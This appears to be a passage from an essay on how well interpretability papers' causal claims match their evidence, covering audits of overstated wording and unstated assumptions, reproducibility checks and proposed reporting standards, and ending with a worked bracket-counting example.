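Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one. The pilot study rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, giving each claim separate rungs for its method and its wording. For methods, training a classifier to read information from activations was rung 1 and activation patching was rung 2. For wording, "correlates with" was rung 1, "mediates" was rung 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" was rung 3. If a paper used only a classifier but wrote that a model "encodes" whether a noun is plural, its wording would be two rungs above its method.

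Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 percent were worded more strongly than their method supported (95 percent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 percent). The wording was one rung too high in 41.1 percent of the scored claims and two rungs too high in 12.4 percent. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64 percent, and papers on practical applications the lowest, 35 percent. Lack of space does not seem to explain the overstatement, because the rate was about 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere.

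The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human oversight. The team checked 43 of the claims against the papers and corrected 16 percent of the entries, mostly because they gave the wrong location for a claim. Seven language models then coded all the claims again. Their agreement on the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was below the preset target of 0.6. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 found 42 percent when it used a fixed prompt. Because the models learned from similar text, they could agree and still be wrong.

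The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say they measured how a reader could interpret the wording, and that nobody should cite the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of their calibration examples was a claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. The method did not strictly justify this claim, although several groups had replicated the findings.

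A deeper problem is that the highest rung combines uniqueness with the kind of evidence a claim needs. Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts "the circuit" there because the phrase suggests that no other circuit exists. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they explain that uniqueness is separate from the rungs, since even the right kind of evidence may fit several circuits. Their checklist for authors also treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which a classifier is enough to justify, but the codebook places "encodes" two rungs higher. The figure of 53.5 percent is therefore fragile, though the inconsistency lends some support to their view that the field has no settled meaning for such verbs.

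Some counterfactual questions, the top rung of Pearl's ladder, are easier to answer for networks than for people. A doctor can't give one patient two treatments at the same moment and compare the results, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing one activation the second time, to see what the model would have done if that activation had been different. Counterfactual questions about concepts are harder. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, the researcher has to know which change in the activations corresponds to recognizing harm.

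### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports one causal conclusion rather than a rival one. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not work through a normally dormant route. For sparse autoencoders, one is that the dictionary recovers the network's own features. Lin and Liu say that prominent autoencoder papers relied on this second assumption without stating it. Other researchers later found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

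Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers from several branches of interpretability, and one person coded them. No paper had a section listing its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None directly tested whether an assumption was false. Five presented a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score separate from the causal claim.

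The audit's coding is open to dispute. It lists no test or sensitivity analysis of the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show that the circuit was incomplete, and they published the ones they found. That looks like a serious attempt to test completeness, even though the paper did not call completeness an identification assumption.

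Two people then coded 30 papers, but only from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They found no dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract has no room for one. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was only 0.26, where 0 is chance. Lin and Liu say that their samples can't show how common the problem is, so the samples are better read as a set of examples.

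*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to run the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90 percent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results supported the conclusions. These figures sound worse than they are, because the team ran the evaluation three times and counted a failure in any run, and many failures came from problems such as missing software packages. But some failures affected the results. In one AI-generated study, a reported correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72, and the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

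### Disclosure, grading and continuing review

Lin and Liu's remedy is for authors to disclose in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where stating assumptions gave critics something definite to dispute, though it did not end disputes about causes.

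Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers some of the same information more briefly. Authors use it to name the exact quantity they measured, compare their method's rung with their claim's rung, list the alternatives they did not rule out, and state where the claim stops applying. Asiaee also provides a reporting checklist for researchers who want statistical guarantees for intervention experiments.

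A disclosure made at publication can't reflect what people learn later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing claims and post replications, failed attempts and corrections too small for a paper. The platform would record which claims depend on which evidence and estimate how certain each claim is. If a claim depends on three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is about 0.73. If a new experiment lowers one assumption's probability to 0.2, the combined probability falls to about 0.16, and the platform could warn everyone who relies on the claim.

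Biology and medicine offer precedents. Biologists use the MIAME standard for the minimum information to report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, and medical researchers use the GRADE system to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for their platform. Its scores would depend on someone's judgment about how strongly each piece of evidence bears on a claim, and a number can make that judgment look more objective than it is. Lan and colleagues intend the scores only as suggestions for people to check.

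Disclosure seems the best place to start because one team can do it without waiting for a platform or a common grading system. It should include the measurement choices the team tried, since Mahale's results show how easily other choices can change the claim.

### The objection to checklists

Authors can get credit for filling in a checklist rather than for thinking about what might be wrong. Bai and colleagues chose checklists to make evaluations easier to compare, but report anecdotally that their AI evaluator found more problems without one, because it was free to look beyond the listed items. Lan and colleagues warn of a false sense of rigor when a study passes. Lin and Liu accept that statements of assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish assumptions that someone has tried to test from those copied from a template.

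Formal requirements could also slow exploration. Researchers who have just noticed a strange pattern can't register a prediction about a mechanism they haven't thought of, and a team that has to rule out every alternative before publishing may never report the pattern.

The usual reply is that exploratory work only needs to be labeled as exploratory. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage such work or make it harder to publish, and Lin and Liu would exempt papers that describe findings without making causal claims. This answers most of the objection, because a label takes one sentence and leaves the research unchanged. It works less well if other people omit the label when they cite the result, or if reviewers treat "exploratory" as a reason to reject a paper. Authors would then have an incentive to make their claims sound stronger.

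### One sentence at three strengths

Suppose a team trains a two-layer transformer on artificial strings of brackets, finds that it counts open brackets along one direction, and writes:

"Language models count open brackets along a single direction."

The team has not examined a language model. It could instead write:

"A small transformer trained on artificial strings can count open brackets along a single direction, so language models might do the same."

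To justify this how-possibly claim, the team needs to show that changing the count inside the small network changes the brackets it writes, and preferably that this result holds when the network is retrained from different starting weights. "Might do the same" is only a hypothesis to test.

If the team then studies a language model, it may be able to say:

"In the one language model we tested, a direction in layer 12 encodes the number of open brackets, and the model uses it to close brackets in Python code."

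The team would have to find the direction on one set of code and test it on another, with the layer chosen before the test. Moving the activation along that direction by the amount that corresponds to one or two brackets should make the model write one or two extra closing brackets, while equally large moves in random directions should not. The result should also hold under other reasonable ways of measuring it.

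A much stronger version would be:

"In this model and four of the five others we tested, an attention head counts open brackets along one direction, and later neurons use the count to determine when to stop closing them."

The team now also needs evidence that the head tracks the number of brackets rather than their types, and that blocking its connection to the later neurons disrupts the model's ability to stop at the right point. It should choose the other five models, and decide what would count as the same mechanism, before looking inside them. Even then, it should not extend the claim to language models in general, because six models that happened to be available are not a representative sample.
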